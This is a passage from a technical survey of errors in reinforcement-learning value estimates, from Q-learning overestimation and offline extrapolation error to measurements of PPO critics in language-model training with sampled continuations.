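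### The highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The most studied error comes from Q-learning, a method that learns action values Q(s, a) and usually acts by picking the action with the highest estimate. To train the estimate for an action, Q-learning moves it towards the target

r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

which is the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state. Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all with a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.1 and +0.1. Every single estimate is right on average. The highest of the ten is above 0.5 in all but one case in 1,024, because taking the maximum picks out whichever action has the luckiest error.

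Thrun and Schwartz worked out the size of this bias in 1993. If the errors are uniform between −ε and ε and there are m actions, the target is too high by up to

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

and the bias reaches this limit when all the actions are equally good. To see why, place m random points between −ε and ε. They split the interval into m + 1 gaps with an average length of 2ε/(m + 1), and the highest point lies one gap below the top. With m = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, the bias is 0.1 × 9/11, or about 0.08. It is 0.03 for two actions and nearly 0.10 for a hundred. If one action is better than all the others by more than 0.2, the maximum always picks that action and the bias disappears.

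Bootstrapping passes even a small bias of 0.08 back to the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. If every state had ten equally good actions and independent errors that added the same bias, the estimate 12 steps before the end would be about 1 too high, which is the entire reward in a pass-or-fail task.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that errors in value estimates don't have to be random to cause overestimation. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Noise, a network that is too small and outdated data can all cause this overestimation.

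Van Hasselt and colleagues then measured overestimation in DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games from screen pixels. DQN trains on a memory of past moves and takes its targets from a *target network*, a copy of the main network that is updated only every 10,000 steps. After training, they ran the best policy and compared its actual discounted return with DQN's estimates. DQN overestimated the return in all 49 games they tested, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew extremely large, and scores fell when the overestimation began.

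Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If the two sets have independent errors, the second does not tend to be too high for the action that the first one picked. Double DQN does this with networks that DQN already has, choosing with the main network and evaluating with the target network. With settings tuned for the original DQN, it raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The score rose from 233% to 617% on Road Runner but fell from 63% to 21% on Centipede. DQN had played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating, since an error that is the same for every action does not change their order.

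Double DQN's target network is a delayed copy of the main network, so their errors are related and some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of action values on different samples and used each to evaluate actions for the other. This method reduced overestimation further than Double DQN and outperformed it in 47 of 57 games.

When a robot's actions are continuous, such as joint torques, an algorithm can't list them all and choose the one with the highest estimated value. The DDPG method instead trains a policy network to do the maximizing, by shifting the action it outputs in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this also produces overestimates under mild assumptions. They then compared the average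 estimate over 10,000 states with the actual returns of 1,000 episodes on two simulated walking robots, and found a clear overestimate on both. The Double DQN fix hardly helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and target networks were nearly the same.

Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. It also updates the policy less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action in the target. Removing only the two-critic minimum had these effects on the average return:

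| Simulated robot | Full TD3 | Without the two-critic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum can make the estimates too low. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this far better than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. In the bandit results of Chung and colleagues, low baselines were more dangerous than high ones, but a low action value has the opposite effect because it steers the policy away from the action. Underestimation is still harmful if it keeps the policy from choosing a good action, and later work, including *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), aimed to correct it in methods built on TD3.

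PPO's critic predicts the average result of the policy's own behaviour, without taking a maximum over actions, so this upward bias isn't built into it. The same bias appears when a language model system generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If ten candidates are equally good and scoring errors are up to 0.1 either way, the chosen candidate's score is again about 0.08 too high on average.

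### Training on fixed data

When a policy tries an overrated action, the return is lower than the critic predicted, and the critic can lower its estimate. This correction can't happen in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on a fixed set of recorded actions and never acts during training.

Suppose the records of many bug fixes contain repairs and patches, but no module rewritten from scratch. The critic still estimates the value of a rewrite by extrapolating from actions that look similar. If it estimates 0.9 and the true value is 0.1, the policy shifts towards rewriting, and the records contain no rewrites that could correct the estimate. Bootstrapping then spreads this overestimate to earlier states.

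Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this *extrapolation error*. For deterministic environments with a separate table entry for each state and action, they proved that the data give exact values for a policy, whatever the rewards are, if and only if the policy sticks to state-action pairs in the data. They then trained DDPG offline on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

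- a million steps from an agent that learned with a lot of random noise in its actions, to cover many situations;
- the experience of another DDPG agent, which the offline agent received while that agent was still learning from it;
- a million steps from a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The second case is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the offline agent did worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. When trained on the expert's data, the offline agent quickly switched to actions the expert never took, because its critic overestimated their value.

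The proposed fix, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second model to suggest actions similar to those in the data, and the critic is used to choose only among these, with small adjustments. The method matched or beat the policy behind the data in every test, although copying the expert worked best on the expert's data. It also clearly outperformed a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time, which shows that learning with a critic can improve on the behavior in the data as long as the policy keeps to actions similar to those the critic was trained on. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari games, found that existing offline methods did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and that a version of batch-constrained Q-learning did better than the other offline methods.

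Most reinforcement learning for language models has some protection against inaccurate value estimates, because the current policy keeps generating new rollouts. If the critic overrates tidy-looking code, the policy writes more of it, the tests fail, and the critic can learn from the failures. This protection is missing when a model trains only on stored transcripts, or when the scoring model stays frozen while the policy learns to produce text unlike the scoring model's training data.

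### When bootstrapped estimates diverge

Under some conditions, more training makes value estimates worse without limit. A simple example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) has two states, the first leading to the second. The estimated value is w for the first state and 2w for the second, where w is the only learned parameter. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0.

When w starts at 1 and only the first state is updated, that state's estimate is 1. With γ = 0.99, its bootstrapped target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises w. This raises the target by almost twice as much as the estimate, and the gap widens. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and w exceeds 10,000 after 100 updates. If the updates instead followed the process as it runs, they would reach the second state several times for each visit to the first, and those extra updates would bring w back to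 zero.

The example combines *function approximation*, bootstrapping and *off-policy* data, which Sutton and Barto together call the *deadly triad*. With function approximation, states share parameters, so correcting one estimate changes others. Data is off-policy when states appear in training at different frequencies than they would under the policy whose value the critic is learning. Leemon Baird had published another small counterexample in 1995, which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, needs no deep network.

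DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, yet it learned to play many Atari games. To investigate why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, with three runs each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called it *soft divergence* when estimates exceeded this bound.

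Among runs that used ordinary Q-learning without a target network, 61% showed soft divergence. Estimates often rose above a million and then returned to a plausible size, and none of the runs diverged without limit. In a version of the two-state example with one more adjustable parameter, the estimates likewise seem to explode at first and then settle at the correct value of zero.

Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in only 21% when it first collected ten steps of observed rewards. Training more often on moves with large prediction errors, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Double Q-learning with a target network had a rate of about 10%. In plain Q-learning, big networks showed soft divergence more often than small ones (67% against 53%), contrary to expectation, although the best scores came from big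 networks.

Runs with impossible value estimates usually scored badly, but some with estimates around 1,000 scored fairly well. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the critic still ranking the actions in roughly the right order.

PPO on a language model uses function approximation and usually bootstrapping, but its data come from the current policy or a recent version of it, which makes runaway estimates less likely, though still possible. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recommends on-policy learning because it reduces this risk, but also cites an example in which on-policy training diverged. The benefit of waiting ten steps before bootstrapping is consistent with the case for a high λ in GAE.

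### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Even when estimates don't diverge, bootstrapping can add up small errors over a long task. Fujimoto and colleagues give the formula in their TD3 paper. Let δᵢ be the amount by which the bootstrapped target at step i still exceeds the critic's estimate after training. With γ = 1, the estimate at step t equals the expected value of

(rₜ − δₜ) + (rₜ₊₁ − δₜ₊₁) + … up to the end

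The critic has therefore learned the return minus the sum of all later mismatches. If each mismatch is 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate at the start of a 4,096-step task is off by about 41. If the critic bootstraps only once every 64 steps, there are 64 mismatches, and at the same size they add up to 0.64.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared two DQNs on simulated combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The states form a row, and each has two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. One DQN bootstrapped after each step and the other after 64 steps, and both were trained on data covering every state.

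As the lock got longer, the one-step version deteriorated faster than the 64-step version. Its error against its own targets was about as small, but its error against the true values was much larger and grew with distance from the goal. A bigger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network helped little or not at all. A critic's training loss can therefore be low even when its estimates are far off.

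Park and colleagues then tested four standard offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger improved some results but didn't solve the problem. Bootstrapping over several steps at a time, with the network and training objective otherwise unchanged, gave substantially better results on many of the tasks.

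Value errors caused only part of the difficulty. On the cube task, methods made no progress until they split the policy into one part that chose intermediate goals and another that reached them. SHARSA, which shortens the chain of value estimates and splits the policy, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all.

Shortening the chain also has risks. Multi-step targets include whatever the recorded policy did during those steps, so Park and colleagues had to assume that short stretches of the data were close to optimal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even with unlimited data. This happens even in simple deterministic tasks, so the remedy has limits, although the finding doesn't contradict the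 improvements that Park and colleagues measured.

If a language model's critic is trained at each token mostly to match its own estimate for a nearby token, a reward at the end of a 10,000-token rollout affects early estimates only through a long chain of later ones. Training the critic directly on the final result avoids this chain but makes the targets noisier. The size of the effect may differ in language models, since the lock experiments used fixed data and Q-learning.

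### How accurate were the critics in PPO?

DQN and TD3 depend on action values to choose actions. PPO uses its critic less directly, to provide baselines and part of the advantage estimate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the critics in PPO and in TRPO, an older method that also limits each policy update, on simulated walking and hopping robots.

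The critics predicted their training targets well, even on states that had not appeared in training. But those targets combined the previous critic's estimates with GAE advantages, and when compared with actual returns, the critics' predictions were off by about 50%. As with the combination lock, the training loss was low even though the value estimates were inaccurate.

They also measured how much noise the critic removed by computing the policy update repeatedly from separate batches of rollouts and checking how closely the updates agreed in direction. They did this with the trained critic as the baseline, with no baseline, and with a much better value function fitted to 5 million samples from the current policy. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 steps, the trained critic gave only slightly better agreement than no baseline, while the better value function gave much more.

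Although the inaccurate critic reduced noise only slightly, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward in these tasks. Ilyas and colleagues could not fully explain why, and asked whether the critic does more than reduce noise. The critic still had a lot of room for improvement. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) later found better-fitting critics by testing randomly altered copies of the value network, without collecting more experience. Their policies learned faster and earned higher returns.

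The 50% figure doesn't show how often the critics got the sign of an advantage wrong, because the experiment didn't separate out the error that neighbouring states share.

### GRPO without language

GRPO was designed for language models, so it was initially unclear how well it would do on the standard tests for PPO. In *Learning Without Critics?*, De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) compared the two on five tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), driving a car out of a valley, and getting a two-legged "cheetah" and a humanoid to run. Each method had a million steps of experience and ten runs per task. They also tried PPO with simpler baselines, such as the average return of the batch.

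PPO with its critic clearly outperformed the methods without one on every task except CartPole. Those methods all performed about the same, and GRPO was no better than subtracting the batch average. On CartPole they often beat PPO, which tended to reach the maximum score of 500 and then collapse. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the collapse came from too many updates per batch, a setting they had not tuned, so the CartPole result is weak evidence against critics.

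On the cheetah task, none of the critic-free methods learned anything at γ = 1. It is the only one of the five tasks where an episode can't end early. In the others, a fall or a success ends the episode, so good and bad attempts have clearly different returns. GRPO made progress on the cheetah task with γ = 0.9, which gives less weight to distant rewards.

The methods differed in more than the critic. In the main comparison, PPO used γ = 0.99 and updated after every 128 steps, while the others used γ = 1 and waited for complete episodes. The eight episodes in each GRPO group also had different random starting states, whereas in a language model all the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt. Some of the differences in return therefore came from the starting state and not from the policy. This probably explains why groups of 8 worked better than groups of 64, even though a larger group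 should give a more reliable average.

The running tasks also give a reward at every step. GRPO gives every action in an episode the same score, so an action gets credit even for rewards that came before it. This problem doesn't arise when the only reward comes at the end, as in most language model training on verified answers. De Oliveira and colleagues add that language models start from strong pretrained policies, which produce some successes from the beginning. The Acrobot result is perhaps the most relevant to language models, because the task has sparse feedback and clear endings, and the critic still helped. But Acrobot agents start untrained, so this result isn't strong evidence that a language model needs a critic.

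### TD-Gammon and AlphaZero

TD-Gammon, one of the best-known successes in reinforcement learning, relied on learned values and received a reward only at the end of each game. Gerald Tesauro trained it at IBM in the early 1990s. It was a neural network that estimated the chances of winning from a backgammon position, and it learned by playing against itself, moving its estimate for each position towards its estimate for later ones. To choose a move, the program compared its estimates for the positions that the dice allowed it to reach. After about 1.5 million games, it played close to the level of the best humans.

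TD-Gammon used function approximation and bootstrapping, but it learned from its own current play, so it lacked off-policy learning, the third element of the deadly triad. The dice also helped by forcing it into a wide variety of positions. Tesauro noted that the network's estimates could be noticeably wrong in absolute terms while its choice of moves was excellent. When choosing a move, the network compared positions that were all one move from the current one. Because these positions were similar, it made similar errors on them, and the errors mostly cancelled in the comparison.

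AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play. Its network estimates the value of a position and gives a probability for each move. The value target for every position in a game is the final result, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero therefore trains its value estimates without bootstrapping, so errors can't build up along a chain of estimates as they did in the combination lock.

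Before each move in training, AlphaZero explored 800 continuations, used its network to estimate the value of each new position it reached, and averaged these estimates for each possible move. If the network overrates a move, the search explores it more often, reaches the opponent's strong replies, and lowers the average. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities to match how often the search explored each move, so the search corrects many errors before they reach the policy. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone.

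Final results are noisy targets, and a value network can memorize them instead of generalizing. This happened when DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo's value network on all the positions in a set of human games, because neighbouring positions look almost the same and share one outcome. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When DeepMind instead trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. The same risk applies to a language model's critic when a rollout of 3,000 steps has one test result, because thousands of similar states share a single label.

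Final results can also be used directly as value targets for language models, but search is harder to transfer. AlphaZero had exact rules, a limited number of legal moves, and the ability to return to any position with almost no computation. A language model can also go back to any point in a written solution and generate new continuations, but the number of possible continuations is enormous and each one takes time to generate. For an agent that edits files and runs programs, going back also means restoring the files and programs to their earlier state.

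## Measurements of value estimates inside language models in training

A language model can resume a written solution from any earlier point without a simulator, because the text so far is the whole state. A researcher can stop a solution midway and have the same policy finish it K times. The share of continuations that earn the verified reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the true value at that point, which the researcher can compare with the critic's prediction.

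### Precision and cost of sampled continuations

If the true value is p, the estimate from K continuations has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / K)

When the chance of success, p, is 0.4, the standard error of its estimate is 0.16 with 9 continuations, 0.05 with 100 and 0.03 with 256. A change between two points is harder to measure because both estimates are noisy. With 128 continuations from each point and p near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so a change of less than 0.12 could easily be noise. Detecting a single token that shifts the chance of success by 0.001 takes about two million continuations from each side of the token. Researchers therefore compare points that are a whole reasoning step or hundreds of tokens apart.

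The method also requires generating a lot of text. Sampling 128 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced stopping points produces 1,280 continuations, which are on average about half as long as the full solution. Checking one solution therefore takes about as much text as writing 640 new ones. That is practical for a few hundred solutions, but not for every solution in a training run.

### VinePPO

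Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this method to check the critics that PPO trains for mathematical reasoning, with 256 continuations per reference value. In one test, which was close to what a policy needs from a critic, they sampled five possible next steps from an unfinished solution, found the best one by sampling continuations, and checked whether the critic also rated it highest. The critics did little better than chance (20%).

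The usual training statistics did not reveal this. The critics' explained variance, the share of variation in returns that their predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can reach such figures without distinguishing between individual steps. Suppose the policy solves half of the training problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 based only on the problem, and keeps that prediction from the first token to the last, has an explained variance of 0.81 even though it gives all five next steps the same value.

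Kazemnejad and colleagues then removed the critic from training. Their method, VinePPO, estimates value by sampling nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step. The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. The extra generation made each training iteration slower, but VinePPO outperformed PPO on two sets of mathematics problems and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also had higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy.

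Nine continuations give a very rough estimate of the chance of success. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates can be as high as 0.24, which is larger than the change most steps make. The method still works because the errors are random and independent, so they average out over many updates, whereas a critic's errors tend to persist.

The PPO runs compared with VinePPO used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline and its errors couldn't bias the expected update. VinePPO's better results are therefore good evidence that accurate step values help, but weak evidence that the critic had been pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

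### Flat predictions

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how a critic's predictions change within a single response, to learn why a critic that does well overall can fail to tell steps apart. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics with λ = 1. For each of 64 responses, they sampled 128 to 256 continuations at every twentieth of the response's length.

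The measured chance of success often jumped sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction hardly moved or sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. They chose their plotted examples for their large jumps, but a wider comparison of neighbouring points showed the same pattern, with predicted changes clustered near zero. The critic had a warm-up period before the policy began to learn, so the flattening wasn't caused by starting with an untrained critic. As training went on, the critic became better at distinguishing passing responses from failing ones, while a smaller share of the variation in its predictions occurred within responses.

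Their explanation starts with the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the training target is R at every token of the response. Let vₜ be the prediction at token t and v̄ the average prediction over all T tokens. Each error splits into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(vₜ − v̄)(v̄ − R). It vanishes when averaged over the response, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

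(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, which the loss penalizes whether or not the variation is correct. If a critic predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at three points of a response that passes, the loss is 0.25 + 0.087 = 0.337. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

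This penalty can't be the whole explanation, because squared error averaged over enough rollouts is still lowest when every prediction equals the true value. Suppose a solution starts with a 0.5 chance of success and reaches a midpoint where the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. An accurate critic has a variance penalty of 0.04, but the first term of its loss falls to 0.13, so its total loss is 0.17. Flat predictions have a lower loss only while the critic can't distinguish good midpoints from bad ones.

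The second part of the explanation is that this is hard to learn because neighbouring states in a response differ by one token, so the critic's internal representations of them are nearly the same. If the last layer computes the prediction as vₜ = w · hₜ, where hₜ is the representation at token t and w is a list of learned weights, the gradient for w is 2(vₜ − R)hₜ. Thousands of tokens with similar hₜ and the same R then produce nearly the same update, which pulls all their predictions the same way. Li and colleagues found that gradients were similar throughout training, though less so for tokens further apart. DeepMind had a related problem with AlphaGo's value network, and solved it by taking each training position from a different game.

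To test the idea outside language, they trained critics on FrozenLake, a slippery grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and where the true values are known. With the same training settings, predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. But the agent probably also visits each square less often on a larger grid, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of task size from the effect of too little training.

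### Training the critic on three states per response

The proposed remedy, SP³O (sparse PPO), computes the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth at 95% for responses of 6,144 tokens or more. The critic still estimates value at every token, and the rest of PPO stays the same. Measured against sampled continuations, the squared error of the predictions, after subtracting each response's average, fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The new critic was trained at these same points, so the figures may overstate the improvement elsewhere.

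The policy also improved, with the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rising from 37.6% with PPO to 45.6%. Using up to eight points per response worked about as well as using three, while using 16 or 64 gave results close to those of ordinary PPO.

With three points placed at random, accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. By the argument above, random placement should have helped, because it also limits the variance penalty to three predictions and usually leaves hundreds of tokens between them. The location of the points evidently matters a great deal, and covering the ending is particularly important. Without the extra point at 95%, the share of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%, although accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

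### Critics that separate right from wrong near the end

Wang, Li and colleagues had reported a related pattern in *SPPO* (April 2026). They plotted a PPO critic's predictions for correct and incorrect solutions to ten randomly chosen problems. The two sets of curves overlapped until the last few tokens, and the team concluded that the critic responds to cues near the end of the text and assigns credit by position instead of by what a step contributed.

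The plots alone don't prove this, because they compare predictions with final outcomes and not with sampled continuations. If a solution's outcome is undecided until the last line, even an accurate critic's curves stay together until then. The continuation measurements by Li and colleagues are stronger evidence, since they show that the chance of success jumps in the middle of responses. The advantage shrinks to zero once the answer is clear, which is correct because tokens written after the outcome is settled have a true advantage of zero.

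SPPO (sequence-level PPO) uses a critic that predicts the chance of success from the prompt alone, without estimating intermediate values. Every token receives the same advantage, the outcome minus that prediction. This resembles GRPO but needs only one rollout per prompt. On 200 prompts that the policy attempted 64 times each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured pass rates. They were too high for prompts that the policy almost never solved, at around 0.5, and too low for those it almost always solved, at around 0.8. A 7-billion-parameter model did as well with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic as with one of its own size, so predicting the difficulty of a problem seems to be much easier than solving it.

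### The State Value Estimation Benchmark

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, turned the continuation method into a benchmark. They collected unfinished solutions in five areas, kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time, and used 20 continuations from each state as the reference. The policy stayed fixed while the critic trained, so the critic's target didn't change.

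On mathematics problems that the critic had not yet seen, its mean absolute error was 0.161 with λ = 1 and 0.169 with λ = 0.95. GRPO's group average had an error of 0.164. Even after training on the same problems, the critic's predictions stayed very close to the group average and were only slightly more accurate. A second set of tests, on a model with 3 billion parameters, gave the critic this advantage of having seen the data:

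| Estimate | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average of 40 rollouts | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, data already seen | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

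*Mean absolute error against 20 sampled continuations. Lower is better.*

Two extra continuations from a state thus gave a more accurate value estimate than the trained critic in every area. However, the reference value is an average of only 20 continuations, so it is noisy. At a state with a true value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would differ from the reference by about 0.09, so part of every number in the table comes from this noise.

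Chen and colleagues propose two estimates that need neither a critic nor more sampling. Numca groups rollouts of the same problem by the numbers that have appeared so far and averages the final rewards within each group. It did best on number-heavy mathematics but was no better than the group average in science. An inherent weakness is that the advantage is zero when a set of numbers appears in only one rollout, because the estimate then equals that rollout's own reward. Hista instead compares the model's internal representations of unfinished solutions and averages the rewards of the most similar ones.

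Adding Hista to GRPO-style methods raised average benchmark scores in 19 of 21 comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 2.3 points. On programming, where Hista's error was about a quarter lower than the group average's, the largest training gain was 0.9 points. A more accurate baseline seems to help modestly when the method already has a reasonable one.

### Predicted changes with the wrong sign

The largest set of measurements comes from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), by a different team from the one behind SPPO. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and with their own method. At five stages of training with each method, they had the policy write eight solutions to each of 64 training problems, then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every solution, about 5.9 million continuations in all.

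One test was whether the critic's prediction rises and falls with the chance of success. In one solution, the policy correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then falsely claimed that x = 0 is the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across all the solutions, PPO's critic got the direction of the change right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last.

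The score on this test excludes intervals with no measured change, which were about half of the intervals in the PPO runs by the last stage. Even a perfect critic would not score 100%, because many of the measured changes are small and their direction is partly noise. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the score using only changes larger than one standard error. In a separate test with a fixed policy, this filter raised an ordinary critic's score only from 50.5% to 51.2%, so noise in the small changes doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor result.

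Their remedy, TPPO (tracking-value PPO), builds each prediction from the previous one. By Bayes' rule, a new token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. If a token is twice as likely in successes, a chance of 0.40 becomes 0.57. In logarithms this is an addition:

log-odds V(sₜ₊₁) − log-odds V(sₜ) = log [P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure)]

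TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It learns only from final outcomes, so the individual numbers may not match the true ratios. In the fixed-policy test, it got the direction of larger changes right only 53.9% of the time, though this was better than an ordinary critic.

The paper also reports that TPPO's advantages agreed in sign with the reference advantages 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did in the later stages of training. This gain may be useful, but it isn't evidence that TPPO ranks steps better. At λ = 1, the sign of an advantage depends only on whether the solution passed, as long as the prediction lies strictly between 0 and 1. The signs can then disagree only if the reference advantage is exactly zero, which happens when every continuation ended the same way as the original solution.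 Any other disagreement requires a prediction outside the range from 0 to 1, which PPO's unrestricted critic can produce.

### Training results

All three methods that change PPO's critic or the way PPO uses it led to better policies than ordinary PPO:

| Method and model | PPO | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| SPPO, 7 billion | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
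| SP³O, 4 billion | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| SP³O, 8 billion | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| TPPO, 4 billion | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| TPPO, 8 billion | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

*Average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks, with eight rollouts per problem for GRPO, SP³O and TPPO, and one for SPPO.*

The SP³O and TPPO experiments trained the same 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on nearly the same seven benchmarks, but with different training problems and settings. Ordinary PPO reached 48.5% in one and 37.5% in the other. That 11-point gap is larger than the gain from either method. In the TPPO experiments, SPPO beat PPO by only 1.0 and 0.5 points on the two models. The SP³O and TPPO papers share several authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

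It is also unclear how much of the gains came from better step values. TPPO's critic improved its directional accuracy by less than three points in the fixed-policy test, yet the trained policies improved by seven or eight. Part of that gain came from a different loss function, which also helped an ordinary critic. In experiments with simulated robots, the critic also mattered more than its modest noise reduction could explain.

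The continuation measurements cover models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on problems with a single checkable answer or program, mostly within 8,192 tokens. They are weak evidence about much larger models or agents that work for hours with tools. Longer tasks could make flattening worse, as the FrozenLake result suggests, but larger critics might detect wrong steps that small ones miss.

### Which errors can misdirect a policy when λ = 1

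The measured value estimates had different faults. A flat critic is uninformative because it gives good and bad steps the same value. Estimates from nine continuations are informative but noisy, with errors that change from one sample to the next. A critic that predicts a rise when the chance of success has fallen sharply gets the direction of the change wrong.

At λ = 1, the proof for baselines shows that none of these faults changes the expected update, but they can make individual updates noisier. The false claim about sin²x is an example. It lowered the chance of success by 0.992, so that chance was at least 0.992 before the claim and at most 0.008 after it. If the solution then fails, an accurate critic gives the claim an advantage of about −0.99 and the later tokens about 0. A critic that stays at 0.5 gives all of them −0.5. A critic that rises from 0.5 to 0.536 after the claim gives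 the claim −0.5 and the harmless tokens that follow as low as −0.536. The two poorer critics therefore penalize thousands of other tokens for the failure, and it takes more rollouts for those errors to cancel.

Even with the accurate critic, the advantages don't isolate the mistake. The correct statement just before the claim also gets an advantage of about −0.99, because at λ = 1 a statement's advantage depends on everything that happens after it. Only the many other rollouts that continue from the same point and pass show that the statement was fine.

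Li and colleagues show that on a finite batch of rollouts, which is all a real training run has, errors in the predicted value changes can shift the update even when their average effect is zero. PPO also makes several updates from each batch and stops rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a limit. A wrong value can alter which tokens reach that limit, an effect the baseline proof doesn't cover.

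Below λ = 1, the faults have different effects. Freshly sampled noise still averages out, which is why VinePPO can use differences between neighbouring estimates. With a flat critic at a constant value c, every one-step difference is zero except the last, so the advantage n tokens before the final one is λⁿ(R − c). At λ = 0.95 and n = 200, the advantage is 0.00004 times its value at the final token, so the early steps get almost no training signal. A critic with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. At λ = 0, with the whole passage treated as one action, the false claim would have received an advantage of +0.036 instead of −0.992, and training would have made it more likely.

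## Training comparisons on single-answer reasoning tasks

In early 2025, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance reported in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that training a language model on mathematics problems with PPO made it worse at mathematics. They traced the failure to the critic, and after they repaired it, PPO scored higher than GRPO. Several later teams built more accurate critics and tested whether these also produced better policies. In most of these experiments, the model writes one long solution and a program checks the final answer.

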